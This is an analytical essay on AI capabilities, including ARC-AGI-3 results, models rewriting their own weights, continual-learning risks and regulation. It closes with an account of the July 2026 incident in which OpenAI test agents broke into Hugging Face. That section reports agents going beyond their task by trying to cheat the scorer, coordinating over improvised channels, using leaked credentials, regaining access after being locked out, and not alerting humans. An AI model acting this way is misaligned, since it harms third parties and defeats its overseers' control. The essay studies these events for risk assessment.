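With the Provider Adapter harness and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even on the games they solved. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent built for these games, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and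 did at least as well as the human baseline on 66% of the levels it cleared. If the pattern holds outside games, defenders can't rely on excessive trial and error to reveal an agent in an unfamiliar system.

### What the second harness adds

Astra's weights were the same in both September runs. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction). The Standard harness resembles Patel's relay of saxophone students, each starting with the last one's notes, while the Provider Adapter is closer to Zvi's alternative of sending the same student back.

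OpenAI had found out in July how much this matters. ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has $64\times64=4{,}096$ cells, so the model could see at most

$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}096}\approx 43$$

screens of its own history. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. Part of what looked like poor reasoning was forgetting caused by the test software.

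TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the semi-private ones. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a version of the agent software OpenClaw that ARC Prize adapted in May. It had memory and could run code, but it scored only 5.2% on the public games. Good memory helps a great deal, but only if the model can work out the rules.

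A scaffold can also contain the answers, or something close to them. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game they hadn't seen, but stayed at zero on another. Chollet regards harnesses made for the benchmark as off limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, so for assessing danger, the higher score is the more realistic guide to what a deployed agent can do.

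A model can also pass its discoveries to another model through saved notes. Agno, a software company, reports in *ARC-AGI Arcade* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% on its own and 96% when it started with notes from GPT-5.6. Agno ran this test itself on public games, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, a system that is poor at finding hidden rules can still use them well once a stronger system has written them down.

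### Why ARC Prize does not call the result general intelligence

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small part of that range of skills. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It repeated this in September, although it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

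It is also unclear how new the games are to recent models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data specific to the genre.

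Astra's near-perfect score is harder to explain that way, because the semi-private games overlap little with the public ones. But the two sets still share a screen format, controls and a design style, and a developer can build thousands of practice games with the same features. Skill gained from that much practice wouldn't count as intelligence in Chollet's sense, though it could still make an agent better at exploring systems that resemble its practice environments, including computer networks.

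In the paper, the foundation claimed that models can automate only domains that their training covers well and that give exact feedback. It also described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach". Astra's result weakens the first claim because nobody gave Astra the rules or goals, although the game does signal when a player finishes a level. The result has little bearing on the second claim because no ARC game requires a new paradigm.

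### Open problems in mathematics

The designer of an ARC game knows its solution, but nobody has a solution to an open problem in mathematics, so a model can't have memorised one from its training data.

OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving several such problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory. The conjecture concerns any network of points and lines that stays in one piece when any single line is removed. It states that closed loops can always cover such a network so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. If OpenAI is right, skill at proving theorems doesn't guarantee skill at finding hidden rules, because the same model scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. The harness accounts for some of that low score, but even with better memory the model won well under half the available points on the easier public games.

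Problems with known answers are no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. But on Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, which uses open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved only 2 of the 68 problems, or about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. Epoch chose the problems beforehand, so this rate counts failures as well as successes. Models might solve more with a larger budget, so the rate is not a limit on what they can do.

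In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If a Lean proof passes, people mainly need to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to go through them. We also can't work out a success rate from the 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried.

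In November, Zvi mentioned a larger claim in passing in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that Claude had helped produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He put off discussing it for a week. The claim needs independent checking before it can count as evidence.

Even if only a modest share of these proofs is correct, it is no longer plausible that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. But a proof of an open statement may combine known methods in a new way without adding a new concept. For example, Cayley's contemporaries could have proved many new facts about systems of equations without thinking of a matrix as an object that can be added and multiplied.

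### Which route needs which kind of novelty

An agent discovering hidden rules gets feedback from its environment after every action. Someone trying to prove an open statement may work for a long time without feedback, but the statement is fixed and a program can check a finished formal proof. Someone inventing a concept has neither regular feedback nor a fixed problem, because nobody has stated the problem in the right terms, and it may take years to see whether the new terms are useful. Byrnes doubts that a frozen model could even learn a deep new set of concepts from a textbook, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor a list of solved problems refutes him.

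A short break-in mostly requires finding hidden rules, because the intruder has to learn how a particular network is set up. Unlike an ARC game, a network can change between turns. Taking few actions is an advantage, since each one might alert somebody. Some break-ins also depend on a software flaw that nobody knows about. Looking for one resembles work on an open problem because there may be nothing to find, but a working exploit immediately proves that the flaw exists. Neither task requires a new concept, so an inability to invent concepts would not prevent short operations.

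Operating independently for months doesn't obviously require a new concept either. Some fraudsters have deceived institutions for years using familiar ideas. But ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of whether an AI can deal with people who adapt over months, because its rules stay fixed within a game and successful human attempts took about eight minutes on average.

Research on AI could call for all three kinds. An agent can test a change to a training program much as it tests a move in a game, and proving that an algorithm works is ordinary mathematics. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo expect much progress from roughly this sort of work. Byrnes suspects that lasting learning in the weights depends on an idea nobody has had yet. If he is right, such an agent could speed up every experiment around that idea without coming up with it.

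## Experiments in changing a model's weights after training

Researchers have already found several ways to change a model's weights after training. These are cruder than human-like learning, and Byrnes may be right that human-like learning in the weights needs a new idea. In some methods, engineers decide in advance which weights can change and when. In the latest, from November 2026, a language model inspects its own weights and rewrites some of them. These changes last, unlike text in a context window. However, most of the experiments used small models, and the most striking gains came from abilities the models already had.

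### Fast weights, slow weights and documents turned into weights

An ordinary language model's activations change with every token, but its weights don't change after release. In November 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed Nested Learning, which adds update rates between these two extremes. In their prototype, Hope, some blocks of weights update after a few tokens of input, others after many more, and the slowest hardly ever. A fast block can pick up details from recent text, and a slower block may have absorbed whatever kept recurring before new material overwrites the fast one.

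The Hope design restored most of the models' ability in Manchu after they had learned Kalamang. Versions with up to 1.3 billion weights also did somewhat better than transformers of similar size at ordinary language modelling. The Manchu result is progress on catastrophic forgetting, but learning two languages in a row is a much smaller test than a year of varied work.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, took a different approach in early 2026 with Doc-to-LoRA. A second network reads a document and produces a small change to the first model's weights. If $W$ is one of the model's matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the change is the product of a tall, narrow matrix $B$ and a short, wide matrix $A$:

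$$W' = W + BA$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and a width of 8, the second network has to produce about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Sakana trained this network so that the changed model answers questions without the document as the original model would with the document in its context window. That training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards processing each new document takes less than a second. In one test, the model recalled a single fact hidden in a long text, even when the text was more than four times as long as its context window.

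Doc-to-LoRA is therefore a fast way to store a document's contents, but Patel's editors learned from their audience's reactions, which nobody had written down for a second network to process.

### A model that writes its own study notes

In SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, the model writes its own training data. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program then trains the model on those statements, using low-rank adapters like Sakana's, and quizzes it without the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage, and the researchers use reinforcement learning to train it to write more like the ones that led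 to better quiz results.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered about 33% of the questions correctly without adaptation, and training it on the passages themselves barely helped. With SEAL, its score rose to 47%, according to Inc. Russia. SEAL's notes probably work better than the passages because they state each fact in several ways, so the model learns more than the wording of a single sentence.

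SEAL depends on the quiz because its own training requires questions with known answers to tell good notes from bad ones, and a new employee's documents rarely come with them. Each self-edit also takes tens of seconds. More seriously, performance on earlier tasks fell considerably as the researchers applied successive self-edits, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025). SEAL thus stores facts in the weights, where they outlast the session, but learning later facts can erase them.

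### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

SEAL's model writes text, and an ordinary training algorithm changes the weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues, most of them at MIT, published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model changes the weights itself. They gave GPT-6 Astra the roughly 0.8 billion weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and a Python session to analyse them. Astra could run the small model on practice problems in up to 50 batches but couldn't compute gradients.

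When the small model reasoned before answering, it nearly always fell into a loop, writing variations on "Wait, let me reconsider" until it ran out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers ran out of tokens this way, and it scored 7.9%. Astra traced the loops to one pattern of activations and changed 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016% of the total. The score rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell to 33%.

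The edit is simple enough to write down. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the model's running activations. Let $u$ be a list of numbers of length 1 that points in the direction of the unwanted pattern. The layer writes $u^{\top}Wx$ in that direction. Replacing $W$ by

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W \quad\text{gives}\quad u^{\top}W'x = (1-\alpha)\,u^{\top}Wx,$$

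and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ as it was. With $\alpha = 1$ the layer writes nothing in that direction. Accounts of the experiment usually say that Astra removed the looping direction. But Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the two sets of weights and found $\alpha = 6$, which multiplies the signal by −5. Astra had reversed it and made it five times stronger.

### What the replications found

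Syed's rerun under MIT's settings gave 52.1%, counting only finished answers, so the gain is real. But those settings allow 32,768 tokens per answer and penalise the model for reusing tokens. Without the penalty, the edited model scored about 19% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 24% with a limit of 8,192. A user could also have avoided most of the problem by switching off the model's reasoning mode instead of changing its weights, since the unedited model scores 41.0% that way.

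Ordinary training was a strong alternative to Astra's edit. Syed trained only the 140 weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers, and raised the model's score at the 4,096-token limit from 15.4% to 39.0%. A slightly larger edit needed only 50 examples and two minutes of training on one graphics processor. At the full limit, however, Astra's edit beat every edit Syed trained, and combining it with a weakened version of one of them gave a score of 62.2%. Syed tentatively suggests that Astra's edit does more than switch off a loop and improves the reasoning itself, while the trained edit makes the model stop when it has finished.

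A second replication reached a similar score with different edits. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same small model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised its score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many batches it was allowed. Claude worked on the output rather than the internal direction. It changed the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and it rescaled the last layer, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The rescaling alone accounts for about a third of the gain, and a user can get the same effect by raising the temperature setting. No edit helped Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and MIT had found the same with Astra.

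Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined a different part of the MIT work, in which Astra writes whole networks from scratch. Astra's networks for the game Breakout again played well. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network were nonzero, and two models independently translated a network of this kind into a short Python program that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra had in effect worked out a strategy and written it into the weights. On recognising handwritten digits, which no one can do well with a short program, Astra's networks averaged about 50%, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

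Digit recognition matters for learning on the job because knowledge that doesn't fit in notes, such as an editor's feel for a good clip, seems to resemble it more than a simple rule does. A rule such as "book this client's deliveries by project" is easy to state and so perhaps easy to compile into weights, but it is just as easy to put in a note.

Direct editing is also imprecise. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, found that models can't yet reliably patch a large language model without damaging something else. Hindustan Times notes that the models in the MIT work are thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that Astra was probably able to do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing similar experiments.

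### A model that edits itself

Two weeks after the MIT post, Fan, He and colleagues published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), in which a model edits itself without help from a stronger one. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. In each session, it could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to read its activations or to compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked it from using gradients and from changing the output layer or the last rescaling step. The limits on those two parts rule out most of what Claude did in Kundu's experiment.

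This model also had trouble stopping. It hit the 4,096-token limit on 80.5% of its practice answers, but 96% of the answers it finished were right. In one session it compared its activations on 20 finished answers with those on 20 unfinished ones, and used the difference as its direction $u$. Its first edits, in the late layers, made things worse. It dropped them and instead removed 5% of the direction at layer 8 ($\alpha = 0.05$). On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

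Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it once on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. They report that in the first eight sessions run this way, the model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in three. The first edit gained 0.5 points, too little to rule out chance, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The second gained 4.0 points, and the third, from the eighth session, gained 6.6, for a score of 63.8%. The third edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, so fewer answers ran out of tokens.

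The model was right to withdraw its edits in five of the eight sessions, since a bad edit can ruin a model's performance. Fan and colleagues gave the same task to smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-weight model never managed to make an edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, then withdrew all its changes at the last moment. The 9-billion-weight model submitted its edit without any sign that it had worked, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

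In another experiment, the researchers filled eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%. The repair also helped on image problems that the model hadn't used in its tests, where the copy regained 83% of the original's accuracy.

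The evidence comes from one team and one family of models, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by late November. As in the MIT work, the largest gains on undamaged weights coincided with the models finishing more of their answers. Helping a model finish its answers is useful, but it isn't the same as teaching it new skills.

### Why restarting is not continual learning

Fan and colleagues write that over eight consecutive sessions the accuracy of the model in use only rises. That sounds like a system learning from experience, but each session starts from the original weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for those weights and $\Delta_k$ for the edit from session $k$, the model in use after that session is

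$$\theta_k = \theta_0 + \Delta_k, \quad\text{whereas continual learning requires}\quad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + \Delta_k.$$

The model with 63.8% accuracy contains nothing from the session that reached about 61%, because the new edit replaced the old one. A worker who learned this way would forget Monday's lesson before starting Tuesday's. The rise in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the sessions didn't influence each other, three submitted edits would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance.

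The second equation isn't enough either, because the model also has to keep its old abilities and the lessons have to differ. All eight sessions dealt with the same fault on the same kind of problem, so they couldn't show whether a model would retain a lesson in accounting after one in contract law.

Two other groups did let edits build on each other. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B edits its weights, and the edited model then writes the next edit. Over five rounds, its accuracy on new problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. This is much closer in form to continual learning, but the gain is small and was measured on one set of tasks.

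Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported much larger gains in *Self-WSP*, but the explanation for those gains is less flattering. They used the same looping 0.8-billion-weight model as MIT and had it propose edits to itself. A program tried each edit on practice questions and kept it if the score went up. The best run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2%. The best run on MATH-500 raised it from 7.0% to 32.2% over many rounds of stacked edits.

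The model's proposals showed little understanding of what the edits would do. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, and the program kept only 12% of the rest. When the list of weights began with the first layer, the model mostly edited that layer. Its entire stated reason for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is \$11", copied from a practice answer. Under the same budget, random edits did as well as the model's on the word problems, though not on MATH-500. Ordinary runs also gained far less than the best ones, about 25 points on the word problems and 8 on MATH-500.

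Ling and colleagues also ran a version in which the editor kept its original weights and only the problem-solver changed, and it did about as well. Recursive self-improvement depends on each model being better than the last at making improvements, but here improving the editor brought no clear benefit. This may be due to the model's very small size more than to a problem with the idea.

Their result also qualifies the claim by Fan and colleagues that the ability emerges with scale. A model far too small to run its own experiments still improved a great deal once a program did the testing and selecting for it. The 27-billion-weight model added the judgement to test its own edits and drop the bad ones, and a scaffold can supply part of that judgement. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) makes the related point that a better benchmark score may come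 from search rather than from understanding the weights. This is a serious objection for a theory of machine understanding, but it matters less for an assessment of danger, because an edit works equally well whether it was found by luck or by insight.

### How much of the gap has closed

To learn on the job, a model must remember what it learns (retention), learn it quickly (speed), keep its earlier abilities intact (stability) and be able to learn about almost anything (breadth).

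| Method | Progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Stability, in a few short sequences of tasks | Breadth, and results at the scale of leading models |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Speed, for facts in a document | Skills learned from feedback |
| SEAL | Retention of facts from short passages | Stability |
| Astra's edit of a small model | A fast, lasting repair | New knowledge |
| Fan and colleagues | The same without a stronger model | Lessons that add up |
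| *Recursive Self-Editing* | Edits that add up over five rounds | Larger gains and more varied tasks |

Retention and speed have improved the most and breadth the least, and no method in the table combines all four. These experiments therefore don't refute Patel's claim that models can't learn on the job as people do, though it is no longer fair to call a model "frozen" for anyone with access to its weights.

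Dangerous autonomy also depends on whether an agent has access to its weights. An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers can't edit the weights, however well it understands them. An agent running an open model on rented hardware could, and so could one that had stolen a copy of its own weights. Cost would not be a major obstacle, since the sessions that produced the largest gains in Fan and colleagues' work each took a few hours on a single graphics processor. At present, such an agent would mainly gain a way to fix recurrent faults, like failing to stop. It would still do better to keep passwords and plans in notes.

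### What companies do with deployed models

Frontier laboratories have disclosed little about models learning after release. The updates they describe are new versions that staff train and test before replacing the old ones, rather than models that change as they work. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of one such update in May 2025. In about a year, it had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The latest, in April, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so eager to please that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

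Cursor, which makes software for programmers, uses a much shorter cycle, about two hours, to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. As it described in September 2025, it releases a version, collects data on which suggestions people accept, trains on that data and releases the next version. This is close to the regular retraining that Kokotajlo expected, but for one narrow skill with an immediate signal of success. Cursor's example shows that frequent updates are practical where users grade every output, and the GPT-4o episode shows that such training can go wrong when the grades reward the wrong behavior.

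### How learning after release would change the risk

A 2026 analysis of continual learning and safety classifies updates by whether they are bounded or unbounded, legible or inscrutable, and individual or shared. These distinctions are useful because "continual learning" can mean anything from a file of customer preferences to a model that rewrites itself without limit.

An update is bounded if what it can change is limited. A low-rank adapter for one client's invoices is fairly well bounded, and it can be removed. Unbounded updates can accumulate until the model is effectively a different system, and its values may change along with its skills. In earlier training, the model learned to refuse to help with crimes and to answer honestly, so these behaviors are as vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting as its knowledge of Manchu. Rewarding the model for its score on mathematics practice problems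 does not protect them.

Two experiments give direct evidence that small changes can have this effect. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in many chat models, a single direction in the activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Removing it, with the same formula as above and $\alpha = 1$, largely stops the refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Neither group was studying a model that learns on the job, but such a model would go through many small changes that nobody had designed with safety in mind. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and whether answers finish, but not whether the edited model still refuses the requests that the original refused.

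A test that looks strict can also miss drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each update lowers that by 0.1 points. A company that compares each version with the previous one, and raises the alarm at a drop of 0.5 points, will approve a hundred updates and end up with a model that refuses 89%. Comparing each version with the original would have triggered the alarm at the fifth update. Even that comparison covers only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and OpenAI hadn't thought to test for flattery. Safety tests made before release can therefore go out of date, as Yejin Choi warned.

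Updates are legible if people can read and understand them, and saved notes are the best case. Fan and colleagues point out that each of their edits is code that a person can inspect and undo. But someone who reads "remove 5% of this direction in layer 8" knows exactly what changed but almost nothing about what the change will do. The chair that cost \$11 shows that the model's own explanation may be no help. Reading the weights directly is also at an early stage. Goworek and colleagues had Astra look for small language models that had been deliberately poisoned. It picked out a model poisoned during its main training in 10 of 10 runs and one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10, but it never found what triggered the bad behaviour or described that behaviour.

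If each customer's copy of a model learns separately, a bad lesson stays in one copy, but a company with 10,000 customers has 10,000 models to test. If the company instead pools the copies' lessons into shared updates, it has one model to test, but a bad lesson reaches every customer at once. This pooling excites Patel and worries Sutton. It also means that an attacker who could teach one copy something harmful would not need to reach the others.

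Learning after release could also make systems safer. A developer could correct a dangerous mistake the day it was discovered, without waiting for the next version. A model that remembers being corrected needn't repeat the error with every new user. The repair of the damaged copy suggests that models might one day find faults in each other's weights, including deliberate ones. These benefits are easiest to get from updates that are limited and easy for people to understand, such as a correction that a person has approved. Competition may push companies away from such updates, because an unrestricted learner that pools its experience would probably improve faster.

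### Rules for a product that keeps changing

Many rules for AI assume that the model people use is the same one that was assessed. The European Union's AI Act partly allows for later changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but for systems that keep learning, the law exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical devices agree on planned changes beforehand, along with the tests for each. Both schemes suit bounded updates but not unbounded learning, because nobody can list in advance what such a system will learn.

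As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model responsible as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. This threshold is based on the assumption that a small amount of computation changes a model only a little. But Syed's edit of 140 weights took minutes and more than doubled a model's score, and Fan and colleagues used no training.

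Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve each new version a model makes of itself, after it has been evaluated for both safety and task performance. But a customer whose open model edits itself overnight would fall well below the Commission's threshold for being a provider, and the original developer would never have seen the edited model.

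## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

Over a weekend in July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike with the models in the November experiments, there is no sign that these agents could rewrite their own weights. The break-in therefore suggests that a short operation can succeed without continual learning in the weights.

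Most of the evidence comes from two reports of 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Claims about what the agents believed or wanted are based on that reasoning.

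### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each agent got a program with a known weakness and had to use the weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, with no internet access. Some had enough budget to run for days. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

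Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. When an agent couldn't solve its task, it often looked for a way to cheat. While looking, some agents found traces of other agents in a shared internal store of software packages. On 8 July one of them used the store to ask for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

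Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool one, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

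| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July, early morning | The same agent gets confidential files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others drop their own projects to join in |
| 11 July, afternoon | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stop at about 01:30, while others continue the attack |
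| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing containers (isolated software environments) and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one container to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

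OpenAI's report describes the attack as a search for answers to the test, while METR's concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already calculate the flags, though METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Neither report suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face.

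Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to communicate, but the staff on call decided not to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later.

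After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some in response to the break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The attack had already slowed considerably before Hugging Face shut it down. Many agents stopped at once on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. If OpenAI stopped them, it wasn't to end the attack, because it hadn't yet connected its tests with the break-in.

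### What the weights already contained

Neither report says whether any weights changed during the attack. They probably didn't, because ExploitGym was an evaluation and developers normally keep weights fixed during evaluations. If so, whatever the agents learned about Hugging Face's systems was in their context windows, messages and files.

However, earlier training had changed the weights in ways that mattered. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the package store. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings or communicating through improvised channels. During one of the training runs behind the research model, probing became more common and unauthorised communication became more serious.

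When OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, it deleted every message the agents had left there. Two days later, new agents had built another message board by a different method. OpenAI thinks the earlier training probably made the idea more obvious to them, and deleting the messages couldn't undo the effect of that training on the weights.

This was lasting learning from experience, but it wasn't what Patel means by learning on the job, because OpenAI's ordinary training produced it before the test began and no agent updated itself while working. A developer that keeps training new versions on what its agents do can unintentionally teach them lasting lessons, including ones it didn't want them to learn.

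### A message board in place of memory

About ten hours after the first request for help, a new agent arrived on the board with the same task as the agent that had started it, but a much larger budget. The older agent sent its notes to the new agent, which saw that some of the code had already been inspected and that it didn't need to repeat that work. The new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of agents.

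The board also helped agents keep track of their own work. Sometimes an agent's container reverted to an earlier state, and the agent lost its memory of what it had done since then. Its messages stayed on the board, and agents seem to have saved backups of their notes there for this reason. METR found one agent reading messages it didn't remember sending.

In Patel's saxophone example, each student inherits only written advice. These agents could also pass on working programs, which were among the roughly 6,000 files on the board. A new agent could run a program immediately, without repeating the experiments behind it or fully understanding them. Hacking differs in this important way from most of the work Patel wanted done, because an agent that has found a way into a system can save much of its skill in a file.

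The clearest case of lasting memory came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found files that the earlier agents had left in the package store, which was part of OpenAI's own systems, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. The new agents had different weights and had taken no part in the attack, but the files let them continue where the earlier ones had stopped.

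The board preserved mistakes too. The first agent wrongly told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organised days of work around that belief. Agents also accidentally impersonated each other, overwrote shared files and announced theories based on very little data. Other agents corrected some of these errors, but not the one about the scorer.

The agents couldn't easily have tested that belief, because each could submit only once, and submitting ended its run before it could see how it was scored. A single agent couldn't try again, just as nobody can rerun the election campaign in Patel's example. The board partly solved this problem, because some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to risk their own tasks so that others could learn about the scoring. They learned a few details this way, but by 13 July METR had seen no general method of fooling the scorer.

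There is also some evidence that the agents learned from very few examples. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to try to force its container to reset and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. The group had learned from one failure, without any change to the weights. After seeing only one or two waves of resets, agents also predicted when the next would come, but the predictions METR describes were wrong. Nobody has measured how efficiently the group learned overall.

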